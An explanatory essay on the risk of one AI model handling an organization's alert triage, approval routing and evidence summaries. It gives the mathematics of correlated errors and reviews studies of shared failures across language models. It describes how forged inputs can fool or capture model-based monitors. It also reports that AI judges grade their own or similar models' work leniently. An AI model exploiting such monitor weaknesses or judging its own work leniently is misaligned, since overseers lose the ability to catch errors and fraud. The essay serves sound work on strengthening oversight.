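# Single points of failure when one AI system mediates an organization's oversight

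## One AI system in three oversight roles, and the arithmetic of shared errors

Organizations guard against mistakes and dishonesty by having more than one person check anything that matters. The employee who orders goods does not also pay for them, a large payment needs a second signature, and someone in another department follows up on whatever the fraud software flags. An organization's overseers are the people with authority to stop, approve or investigate what it does. They cannot read everything, so information has to be filtered before it reaches them. Clerks, forms and fixed software rules used to do most of this filtering, but organizations increasingly give the job to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

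A mediating system is a single AI model or platform that can sort incoming alerts, work out who has to approve a payment, and summarize the evidence for the approver. It can also become a single point of failure, a component whose failure alone defeats the whole arrangement. In January 2016, part of the Nipigon River Bridge failed, cutting the only road within Canada between the east and west of the country. That dependence was visible on a map, but dependence on a mediating system is harder to spot because the organization chart still shows an analyst, a treasury and an approver, each apparently checking the others.

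### One payment, followed through

An imaginary manufacturer owes its packaging supplier $64,000. Two days before the payment is due, it receives a forged e-mail that appears to come from the supplier, with the usual invoice attached but a new bank account number on it. A fixed rule in the payment software raises an alert because the number differs from the one on file. The company uses one AI model for every step after the alert.

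The model first triages the alert, using the invoice, the e-mail and the record of earlier alerts about this supplier. It can either place the alert in a fraud analyst's queue or close it with a one-line reason. Suppliers do change banks, the e-mail is well written and the amount matches the purchase order, so the model labels the alert a routine change of details and closes it. The analyst starts the morning with a shorter queue, and nothing on the screen shows that the alert existed.

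The payment still needs approval, and the model selects the approvers based on the amount, the supplier, the pattern of past approvals and the label from triage. A change of bank account with an open alert would have gone to the treasury, where somebody would have phoned the supplier on a number already on file. A routine invoice goes to the head of production, who ordered the boxes and can confirm that they came. The treasury never learns that the payment exists, and the head of production sees the request for approval but not which approvers the model left out.

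The model then reads the invoice, the contract, the e-mail thread and the earlier bills, and writes a four-line summary: known supplier, goods received, amount in line with the order, approval recommended. The original e-mail, two clicks away, shows a new account number and a sender's address that is one letter off the real one. The summary mentions neither, so the head of production, who reads it, can't tell from it that the account has changed.

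The $64,000 goes out because the model wrongly classified the e-mail as genuine. Three people at the company were in a position to stop the payment, and although none of them was careless, all three missed that one error.

That classification caused harm in two ways. First, the triage label was an input to the routing step, so routing inherited the mistake. The company could prevent this by hiding the label. Second, the same model processed the e-mail again at the routing and summary steps, and it would probably classify the e-mail the same way each time even with the label hidden. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between conformity, in which AI agents influence one another as they work, and "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on the same or similar models fail together without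 exchanging messages. Its example, also invented, has five fraud-detection agents tuned from one base model. A new scheme uses wording that the base model consistently misclassifies, so all five agents miss it, and the system shows high confidence because they agree.

Software companies already sell the parts of this arrangement as a package. Ramp, an American provider of expense and payment software, launched its accounts-payable agents on October 7, 2025 (Bramwell, *Ramp Launches Accounts Payable Agents*, 2025). According to Ramp's *AP just became autonomous*, the agents check bills against more than 60 fraud signals before routing them, then summarize the vendor's history, the contract terms and prior bills, and recommend approval or further review. Ramp says decision-makers "skim". It also says that its AI learns routing patterns from past approvals and re-routes bills automatically when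 the amount or vendor changes, whereas older software followed a fixed rule. By Ramp's count in September 2025, the agents had issued 90,000 recommendations and customers had accepted 90% of them. That acceptance rate is equally consistent with excellent recommendations and with customers barely reading them. American Banker's *How AI agents are infiltrating business payments* reports that the agents use technology from OpenAI among other software, so the tasks depend on one supplier, though not necessarily on one model.

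The design in Microsoft's *Using AI Agents to build an agent to monitor invoices* is even closer to the manufacturer's. A single agent matches invoices with orders and receipts, flags discrepancies, writes the risk summary, and recommends whether to approve, dispute or escalate. Microsoft presents this as a demonstration scenario, and product pages can't show how many companies have given all three roles to one model.

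### Error, capture and absence

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) defines a monitor as anything that returns a verdict on an event or a proposed action, whether it is a model, a rule engine or a person. By that definition, the manufacturer's model acted as a monitor at triage. But at the routing step it chose which human monitors would see the payment, and at the summary step it supplied the evidence that the remaining human monitor relied on. An inventory of controls that lists the model as one monitor among several therefore misrepresents its role, because the others depend on it.

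Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail together because of one shared cause. Because one model performed all three checks, the loss of the $64,000 can be described either as a common-cause failure of the checks or as the result of a single point of failure, the model. One can test whether a model is a single point of failure by assuming that it is wrong about a given payment and looking for anything else that would stop the money. If the payment software blocks every transfer to a new account until a named employee has telephoned the supplier, and the model cannot lift the block, then the model is not a single point of failure for this kind of fraud. It may still be one for inflated invoices, which a phone call about bank details would not catch.

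A mediating system ordinarily fails through honest error, meaning that it gets something wrong when nobody is trying to influence it. For example, a supplier accidentally bills twice and writes the invoice number with a hyphen the second time, and the model fails to match the two invoices. An organization can estimate the rate of such errors from past cases whose correct answer it knows.

Oversight is captured when it serves someone who can steer it instead of the organization it is meant to protect. That someone may be an outsider who has learned which phrases get a change of bank account approved, an employee who can edit the model's instructions so that one supplier always counts as low risk, or the company that supplies the model. A forged e-mail that gets through once is a successful trick, and it becomes capture when the sender can rely on the same weakness every month. An error rate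 is a poor measure of this danger because the cases no longer arrive at random. In Zanolini's formal treatment, the set of monitors that fail depends on the proposal they review, so an attacker who chooses the proposal also has some control over which monitors fail. A model that misses one forged e-mail in a thousand may miss nearly all the copies if a fraudster finds that one e-mail and keeps sending it.

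Absence means that the system gives no verdict. If the service goes down or the supplier withdraws it, triage, routing and summaries all stop at once. Everybody notices, whereas an error or a captured system may go unnoticed. The check lets payments proceed in the meantime if it was configured to fail open, and blocks them if it was configured to fail closed.

Zanolini classifies monitor failures differently. A fooled monitor runs its intended code but returns a wrong verdict, either because somebody manipulated its input or because it makes a mistake on its own. A compromised monitor may do anything, and a silent one never answers. These categories suit the designer of a voting rule, who doesn't need to know why a vote is wrong. An organization does need to know, because more accuracy testing reduces unprompted mistakes but does very little about an employee with access to the instructions.

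### How often two checks miss the same problem

The usual argument for a second check is that the two miss rates multiply. Suppose a company's payments include 1,000 real problems a year, and each of two checks misses a share p of them, say 10%. If the checks err independently, the second catches 90 of the 100 problems that the first missed, and 10 get past both. The joint miss rate is then p², or 1%.

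Errors are correlated when they fall on the same cases more often than independent errors would. For yes-or-no outcomes, the standard measure is the phi coefficient, φ. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two lists, one for each check, with a 1 for every problem the check missed and a 0 for every problem it caught. φ is 0 when the checks are independent, 1 when they miss exactly the same problems, and negative when they tend to miss different problems.

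The joint miss rate follows from the definition. A correlation is the covariance of the two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations. Each list has a share p of ones, so each standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) and their product is p(1 − p). The covariance is the joint miss rate minus p². Solving for the joint miss rate gives:

joint miss rate = p² + φ·p(1 − p)

If each check misses 10% of problems (p) and the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.39, the probability that both miss the same problem is 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09, or 0.0451. Out of 1,000 problems a year, about 45 would get past both checks. If the checks are identical, φ is 1 and the formula reduces to p, so all 100 problems that get past one check also get past the other.

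| Each check misses | Missed by both, per 1,000 problems: independent | φ = 0.39 | Identical checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 45 | 100 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 21 | 50 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 4 | 10 |

The value 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average φ over the 36 pairs of models was 0.391. Here it is only a plausible value to calculate with, because it covers wrong answers of every kind on a task that didn't involve fraud. It also describes different models, whereas the manufacturer used the same one throughout.

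One way to picture the formula is that the second check copies the first in a share φ of cases and works independently in the rest. Both checks then miss φ·p + (1 − φ)·p² of the problems, which is the same expression rearranged. At φ = 0.39, the second check catches about 55 of the 100 problems that the first missed, compared with 90 if the two checks were independent.

Better checks still have correlated errors, and as their miss rates fall, multiplying those rates underestimates joint misses by a larger factor. At φ = 0.39, the company has 4.5 times as many joint misses as multiplication predicts when each check has a miss rate of 10%, about 8 times as many at 5%, and about 40 times as many at 1%. A company that gets both checks down to 1% and multiplies will expect one joint miss in ten years, when it should expect four every year.

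The number of problems each check misses is the same across a row of the table. Testing each check separately, however thoroughly, therefore cannot distinguish an independent pair from an identical one. Telling them apart requires running both checks on the same cases and measuring the co-failure rate, the share of cases that every monitor gets wrong.

Correlation has one benefit, which is that it reduces false alarms. If either check can block a payment, and each wrongly blocks 10% of good ones, two independent checks together block 19% of good payments. That share falls to about 15.5% at φ = 0.39, and to 10% if the checks are identical. Having fewer good payments blocked may help explain why shared errors attract few complaints.

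The forged invoice went through three checks, and the correlation between pairs of checks isn't enough to determine how often all three fail together. If each check misses 10% of problems and the checks are independent, 1 problem in 1,000 gets past all three. If every pair instead has a φ of 0.39, the result depends on how the errors are shared. About 40 problems in 1,000 get past if all three checks follow one common verdict in 39% of cases and err independently otherwise. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of share-trading signals from three LLMs, uses a different kind of model, in which each problem has a level of difficulty that is the same for every check and varies smoothly across problems. That model gives about 27 in 1,000. Both results are far above 1 in 1,000, but they differ enough that joint failures should be counted directly where the data allow it.

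### What a panel of monitors is worth

Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785, supports the hope that more checkers bring more safety. It concerns a group that chooses by majority between two alternatives, one of them correct. Modern statements of the theorem, such as the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assume that every voter has the same chance c of being right, that c is greater than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority of an odd-numbered group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

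If three voters are each independently right with probability c, the majority is right with probability 3c² − 2c³. This is the chance that all three are right (c³) plus the chance that exactly two are (3c²(1 − c)). If each voter is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time.

A mediating AI system can undermine the premise that votes are independent. Secret ballots stop voters from influencing one another, but they don't make the votes statistically independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters see the same evidence, use the same concepts and methods, and work under the same conditions, and each of these common causes pushes several votes in one direction. If one voter is wrong, it becomes more likely that the evidence was misleading, and so more likely that the next voter is wrong too. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where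 all jurors have the same evidence* that votes often depend on the facts only through a shared body of evidence, arguably in all courtroom cases. Three approvers who each read the same machine-written summary are in the same position, even if they work in separate offices and never confer.

This limits how much additional approvers can help. In a revised jury theorem from the same encyclopedia entry, voters are usually competent but are more likely to be wrong than right when the circumstances mislead them. Larger groups still do better on the whole, but their accuracy approaches a limit below 100%. Leaving aside cases in which the evidence points neither way, that limit is the share of cases in which the circumstances favour the truth. If a summary misleads its readers in 3 cases out of 100, a majority of approvers will be right at most about 97% of the time, however many sign. In those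 3 cases, adding approvers makes a wrong majority more likely.

*Unanimously Bullish* proves that, for three voters under the smoothly varying model of difficulty, majority accuracy falls steadily as correlation rises, from Condorcet's 3c² − 2c³ to c, the accuracy of one voter. If each voter is right 90% of the time, a correlation of 0.39 gives a majority accuracy of about 92%, a gain of two percentage points over one voter instead of the seven expected from independent voters. The study's data are consistent with this: the majority of the three trading models was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected under independence. The study does not test the proof's assumptions, so the result is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

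A more compact measure is the effective number of votes: how many independent monitors would carry as much information as a given correlated panel. It comes from survey sampling, where a hundred interviews in one village tell a pollster less than a hundred interviews across a country, and it starts from the variance of the panel's average vote. Suppose there are k voters, each right with chance c. If they are independent, that variance is c(1 − c)/k. If the average correlation between pairs is φ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)·φ, as a derivation in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows. Asking how many independent voters would have the same variance gives:

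effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

| Monitors on the panel | φ = 0 | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.39 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| No limit | no limit | 10 | 2.6 | 1.25 |

As the panel grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/φ. Kohli's nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and the first five supplied nine-tenths of that. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6, but halving the correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise the total for the original nine to about 3.5.

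The effective number of votes assumes that all pairs of voters are about equally correlated, but Kohli got a similar result with a second method that does not need this assumption (2.16 votes against 2.18). A more serious limitation is that the effective number does not predict how often a majority vote will be right, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) emphasizes. In that paper's data, a mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models had an effective number of 3.8, while three strong models on their own had only 1.4. The three strong models' majority was still slightly more accurate, at 93.3% against 91.5%. The paper also describes panels in which a small group shares a weakness that the other members lack. The average correlation can then fall while majority decisions become less reliable. An organization should use the effective number to judge how much weight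 to give agreement, and estimate accuracy separately.

### Why a second call to the same model is not a second opinion

Asking the same model again is one of the easiest second checks to run. An LLM's output usually has a random element, so two calls with identical input can return different answers, and the second call will catch some chance errors. It is less likely to catch errors that come from the training, the instructions or the evidence, because both calls share all three.

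Running the same model repeatedly may do little to reduce its errors, because its answers may vary little between runs. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to stand in for individual voters. Over five runs, Anthropic's model Claude gave the same vote every time for more than 99% of the voters, and Meta's Llama did so for 84–90%. Consistent answers can be right, but using five runs instead of one made no statistically detectable difference to the error for the worst-represented group. The errors were systematic, so repetition could not remove them.

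Rewording the question does little to reduce shared errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) examines competition mathematics, where taking a majority vote over many attempts by one model is standard practice. If the attempts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent votes. The study tested whether giving each attempt a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, would make the errors less alike, and concluded that this intuitive idea was wrong. Hossain and colleagues likewise found on one benchmark that judges with different styles of prompt shared their errors as much as judges with the same style.

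A model may also be especially poor at catching its own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images, then had each model judge the wrong answers of all six, with no indication of which model had written each one. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, the paper found that every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of another model. At the manufacturer, the model that closed the alert also wrote the summary, which was the last step at which the closed alert could have come to light.

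*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes four ways a reviewer can be independent. It can be unaware of the conversation that produced the work (context), have no memory of earlier rounds of review (time), not be subordinate to the producer (structure), or be a different model. A fresh call to the same model can provide the first three but not the fourth. To test the effect of using a different model, Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote them found 42.7% of the errors, while one fresh review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7%.

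The gain from adding a different model may be due as much to that model being a better reviewer as to its being different, because two reviews by the strongest of the other models did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. In this experiment, a second call to the same model was a weaker check than a call to another good model, but better than no second check. Two sessions of the same model reviewing the same work had only about half of their combined findings in common, compared with 37–46% for sessions of different models.

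The evidence monitors see can matter more than the model they run on. Zanolini describes three strong models that all judge a payment from the same invoice e-mail. An attacker who forges the e-mail can fool all three, so they amount to "one monitor counted three times". Cheaper models would do better against this forgery if one read the invoice, another the company's own vendor record and a third the supplier's portal, because only one would see the forged document. A second call to the same model can provide some of that advantage. If the manufacturer had made a second call with only the vendor record and the payment order, the model would have had two different account numbers to compare and no e-mail offering a plausible explanation for the difference.

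## How often language models make the same mistakes

If a second call to the same model adds little, a company can ask a different model instead. The benefit depends on how often different models are wrong about the same cases, which several research groups have measured on large sets of test questions since 2025. Their figures cover both how often two models are wrong on the same question and how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models can both be wrong but choose different answers, and anyone who compared those answers would see that at least one is wrong. But if monitors can only allow or block a payment, two that miss a forged invoice will both allow it, so comparing their answers won't reveal the error.

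### The same wrong option

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. On Stanford's leaderboard, Helm, where 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, the average across pairs of models was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

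Random choice is a weak baseline, because a wrong option that expresses a common misconception will attract anyone who holds it. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. On Hugging Face, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on errors, and a shared base architecture with 7.6 points more. On Helm, a shared developer was associated with only 2.2 points more, and accuracy mattered far more. Under the study's fitted equation, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 60% for two average models. An organization that buys the best model from each of two rival companies will see fewer errors, but when both models are wrong, they may be more likely to give the same wrong answer.

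Brand names are also an unreliable guide to which models are alike. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

In the same study, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to office work than an exam is. The study checked whether pairs of models differed from human ratings in the same direction. For a typical pair from different companies, the correlation between these differences was about 0.65. People can reasonably disagree about a résumé, so some of the differences may not be errors.

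### Measuring similarity with CAPA

Two very accurate models agree most of the time because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity that accounts for this. The measure builds on error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often independent models of the same accuracy would be by chance. But error consistency treats two models that choose different wrong options as agreeing, and it ignores how confident each model was.

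Their replacement, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), has the same form:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option when each model's answer is sampled at random from the probabilities it assigns. For one question, it is the sum, over all the options, of the product of the two models' probabilities. The overall observed agreement is the average of these sums across all questions.

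Chance agreement depends on the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, a₁ for one model and a₂ for the other. Independent models would both pick the correct option with probability a₁a₂. CAPA assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly across the wrong options, so on a question with n options they would pick the same wrong one with probability (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1). Chance agreement is the sum of these two probabilities, averaged over the questions.

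Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly and are fully confident every time. Both are right on 60 questions and both are wrong on 20, and on 12 of those 20 they choose the same wrong option. Observed agreement is 72%. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3, or 52%. CAPA is therefore 0.20/0.48, or about 0.42. Error consistency would be 0.52, because it also counts as agreement the eight questions on which the models made different mistakes. When a question has only two possible answers, models that are both wrong must give the same answer. For two equally accurate, fully confident models, CAPA then equals φ, the correlation used in the previous section.

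Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges, models that grade other models' work, favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The researchers used the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself. This is partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but the correlation between marks and similarity still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a much smaller model of its own family as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version, the smaller model had scored 41% and Llama 51%.

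A judge without an answer key can compare an answer only with its own beliefs, so it tends to pass mistakes it would have made itself. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated that of stronger ones, as this mechanism predicts. If the manufacturer in the earlier example used a second model to audit the first one's triage labels, the second model would be most likely to pass the errors that both models make, and the audit report would look reassuring.

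Goel and colleagues also asked whether similarity changes as models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group, so that copying within a company could not produce the result. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that unusual architectures might not be enough to restore diversity. All of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions.

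### Nine judges and a hundred annotators

Kohli's nine judges, worth about 2.2 independent votes, answered 1,000 questions that a hundred people had already labelled. The most common human label counted as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 questions, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time.

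The task was hard for these models, which each got 28–36% of the questions wrong, so an organization shouldn't assume that 9.1% of its own unanimous approvals will be mistaken. The gap between 9.1% and 0.02% matters more. The nine models' unanimous answers were only about as reliable as one good but fallible expert, even though agreement among nine models looks like overwhelming evidence.

People judged more independently than the models did. Kohli drew ten of the hundred human labels for each question and estimated that such a panel was worth about 5.8 independent votes. On two further sets of questions, the estimates were 4.8 and 4.0 for human panels, and 2.4 and 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison somewhat favours people because the most common human label defines the right answer, so the models can mostly agree on one wrong answer but people, by definition, cannot. The estimate also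 treats the annotators as interchangeable strangers, unlike colleagues who trained in the same department.

Changing the wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of the models' output had almost no effect on how similar their errors were. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike, raising the average φ from 0.39 to 0.46. Using models from different companies helped little. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from two companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.9 independent votes, slightly less than a panel of seven judges with the average correlation.

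More elaborate ways of counting the votes did not help much either. Even when Kohli weighted each judge by its known accuracy, the panel recovered only a small part of the accuracy it had lost to correlation, and on three of the four sets of questions the best single judge was more accurate than the panel.

### Forecasts and rough estimates

Models also make similar errors when they forecast events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a yes on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each forecast's error was the probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it did not fall when Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1–0.3 that earlier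 research reported between human forecasters.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because every forecaster's error depends partly on the outcome, which is the same for all of them. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no beliefs about the world. A fairer test would apply the same formula to individual people forecasting the same questions. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro found no sign that the models' biases had spread to Metaculus's human forecasters after ChatGPT appeared, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one estimated.

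*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models on rough numerical estimates made from partial knowledge. At that level, thirty answers are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families. The study lists possible causes of the correlation, including similar training texts, peculiarities of the questions, and mistakes in the answer key.

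### When every model is wrong

All nine of Kohli's judges failed on the same 51 questions, so no voting rule could have produced a correct answer to them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) states the general limit, which is that accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, where β is the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. The limit applies to voting, to routing each question to one model, and to cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and passes on the questions where its confidence is low. Each of these methods returns an answer that one of the models gave. The limit does not apply to a system that can do something else with a case, such as send it to a person who will look at the original documents.

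When monitors can only allow or block, a panel misses the fewest problems if it blocks whenever any monitor does. It then misses only what every monitor misses, but it raises more false alarms.

Most studies report average pairwise correlation. As with the three checks on the forged invoice, it does not determine β for panels of three or more, and the possible values can lie far apart. Take three checks that each miss 100 of 1,000 problems, with 45 misses in common between any two of them, which gives the φ of 0.39 from the earlier tables. At least two very different panels fit that description:

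| Problems, out of 1,000 | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by all three checks | 0 | 45 |
| Missed by exactly two | 135 (45 for each pair) | 0 |
| Missed by exactly one | 30 (10 for each check) | 165 (55 for each check) |

In Panel A, both checks in each pair miss the same 45 problems, with a different 45 for each pair. In Panel B, all three checks miss the same 45. Testing the checks singly or in pairs would give the same results for both panels. If a single objection is enough to block a payment, Panel A misses no problems and Panel B misses 45. If a majority decides, Panel A misses 135 and Panel B still misses 45. A company that knows only the average correlation can't tell which panel is safer or which rule to use.

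Adding models does not help with problems that all of them get wrong. Suppose every model misses the same 2% of problems, and each independently misses 8% of the rest. Three models would then all miss the same 2.05% of problems, and nine would all miss the same 2.00%.

The study measured β for 67 models from 21 providers, and its first release, in June 2026, reported that every model had failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions. A later audit attributed 16 of these failures to defective grading, such as reference answers that no response could match, and one to a cut-off answer. *When every model is wrong at once, no ensemble can win* (2026) gives the corrected count as zero. The first release also reported that every model had failed 10 of 79 graduate-level science questions from which the researchers had removed the multiple-choice options. Most of those 10 had no clear answer without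 the options, and at least one model correctly answered each of the 54 well-posed questions. Across all the tests, one genuine case of every model failing remained, on one of 124 questions in a mixed-subject test, and independent raters found that question ambiguous.

The correction doesn't change the mathematics of the limit, but it removes most of the evidence that the limit matters for a large pool of current models on questions of this kind. Zero co-failures in 330 is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which would be high for a payments department. More importantly, no organization runs 67 monitors, and a panel of three drawn from those models would have a co-failure rate at least as high as that of the full pool.

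A majority vote can miss the right answer even when the co-failure rate is low. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The grading errors in the mathematics test also cast some doubt on the leaderboard results. If an answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are recorded as making the same mistake. Such questions make up a larger share of the recorded errors of better models. Faulty keys could therefore be part of the reason Kim et al. and Goel et al. found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, although nobody has shown how much they contribute.

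### How much agreement would be normal?

Any claim that models agree too much assumes a normal amount of agreement. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that researchers choose this baseline, and that their conclusions depend heavily on the choice. Garg also worked on the leaderboard study by Kim and colleagues.

That study's simulation of a job market illustrates the difficulty. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model, and about 20% of applicants got no interviews. That figure would have been only 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random, but 75% if they had all judged perfectly, because they would all have interviewed the same quarter. Whether 20% is alarming depends on the comparison.

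Two checks' errors can also be correlated because some cases are harder for both. Suppose half of a company's problems are obvious and neither check ever misses them, while the other half are subtle and each check independently misses 20% of them. Each check then misses 10% of all problems. Multiplying those rates gives an expected joint miss rate of 1%, but the true rate is 2%. The correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.11, even though the checks share nothing except the cases.

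To allow for this, Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the answers, and assumes models are otherwise independent. Correlation then counts as excess only if ability and difficulty cannot explain it. On Helm, most of the excess correlation shrank sharply, and some turned slightly negative.

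This result could mean that the models failed independently on the same hard questions, or that the method mistook a shared blind spot for difficulty, since it infers that a question is hard when many models miss it. A second experiment supports the latter explanation. OpenAI's models looked almost independent when the researchers analysed them alone, but the correlation among them reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. Similar models disagree too little with each other for the method to detect their similarity when it analyses only them.

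Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. Statistics alone therefore cannot establish whether models form a monoculture, and researchers have to decide which causes of agreement should not count as monoculture. The paper leaves the question open for the models on Helm. It concludes that some monoculture exists among the more varied models on Hugging Face, because they fall into two clusters that line up with who made them rather than what they are good at.

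This objection weakens some of the main findings more than others. The 60% agreement on Helm is accurate as a description, but it may only reflect that the models faced the same hard questions and tempting options. The rise of CAPA with capability could also reflect difficulty, because CAPA corrects for accuracy but not for how hard the questions are. However, Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the main cause. The objection weakens their finding about judges less, because a judge approves the mistakes it shares with another model whatever the cause.

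Kohli avoided the circularity by measuring difficulty as the amount of disagreement among human annotators. The nine judges' majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% predicted for independent judges, and difficulty explained 7–14% of that gap. Controlling for the difficulty of 62 tasks also made little difference in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), where it lowered the average correlation within a cluster of models from 0.90 to 0.84. But human disagreement cannot identify questions that are easy for people and hard for every language model, which are the ones an organization most needs to know about if it has replaced people with models. Shared errors on those questions would count as monoculture in Kohli's analysis and as difficulty in the reanalysis of the leaderboards.

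When both of a company's checks miss a problem, the company loses the same amount whether the problem was intrinsically hard or the models had learned the same misconception. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the models failed because the invoice e-mail doesn't contain enough information, the company needs another record rather than another model. A model with a different training history might succeed if the first ones failed because their training was similar.

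### Models that favour their own work

Two models can also fail together because one favors the other's output. The extreme case is a model judging its own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then each ranked all eight answers. Every model, including those whose answers were among the weakest, ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges also favored answers from their own model family in all four families tested, after correcting for measurement error.

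That second study links much of the preference to how probable the judge finds the text. If that is the cause, hiding the author's name is unlikely to remove the preference, because a model can find a text probable without knowing who wrote it. A company that uses one model for triage and a newer model from the same family for review should expect some of this leniency.

The preference might extend to comparisons with people. If it does, a mediating system could favor its own summary over an analyst's note that contradicts it, even when the analyst is right. The analyst's work may well be better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

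Self-preference differs from the shared errors in the earlier studies, and it is easier to avoid. An organization can have a different model grade the work, but that model may still have the same misconceptions as the first.

### From test questions to oversight

Leaderboard results show that models from different suppliers don't necessarily make different errors, but the correlation between their errors can't be converted directly into a number of missed frauds. The correlation usually covers every kind of wrong answer, whereas an overseer cares mostly about bad cases that a monitor passes. The test questions are also a broad sample, not chosen to deceive the models, and all the models read the same text. In an organization, real problems are rare, some come from people looking for a weakness, and different monitors can have different evidence. Many of the models in these studies have also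 since been replaced by better ones. Finding out which approval monitors fail together requires testing them on approvals.

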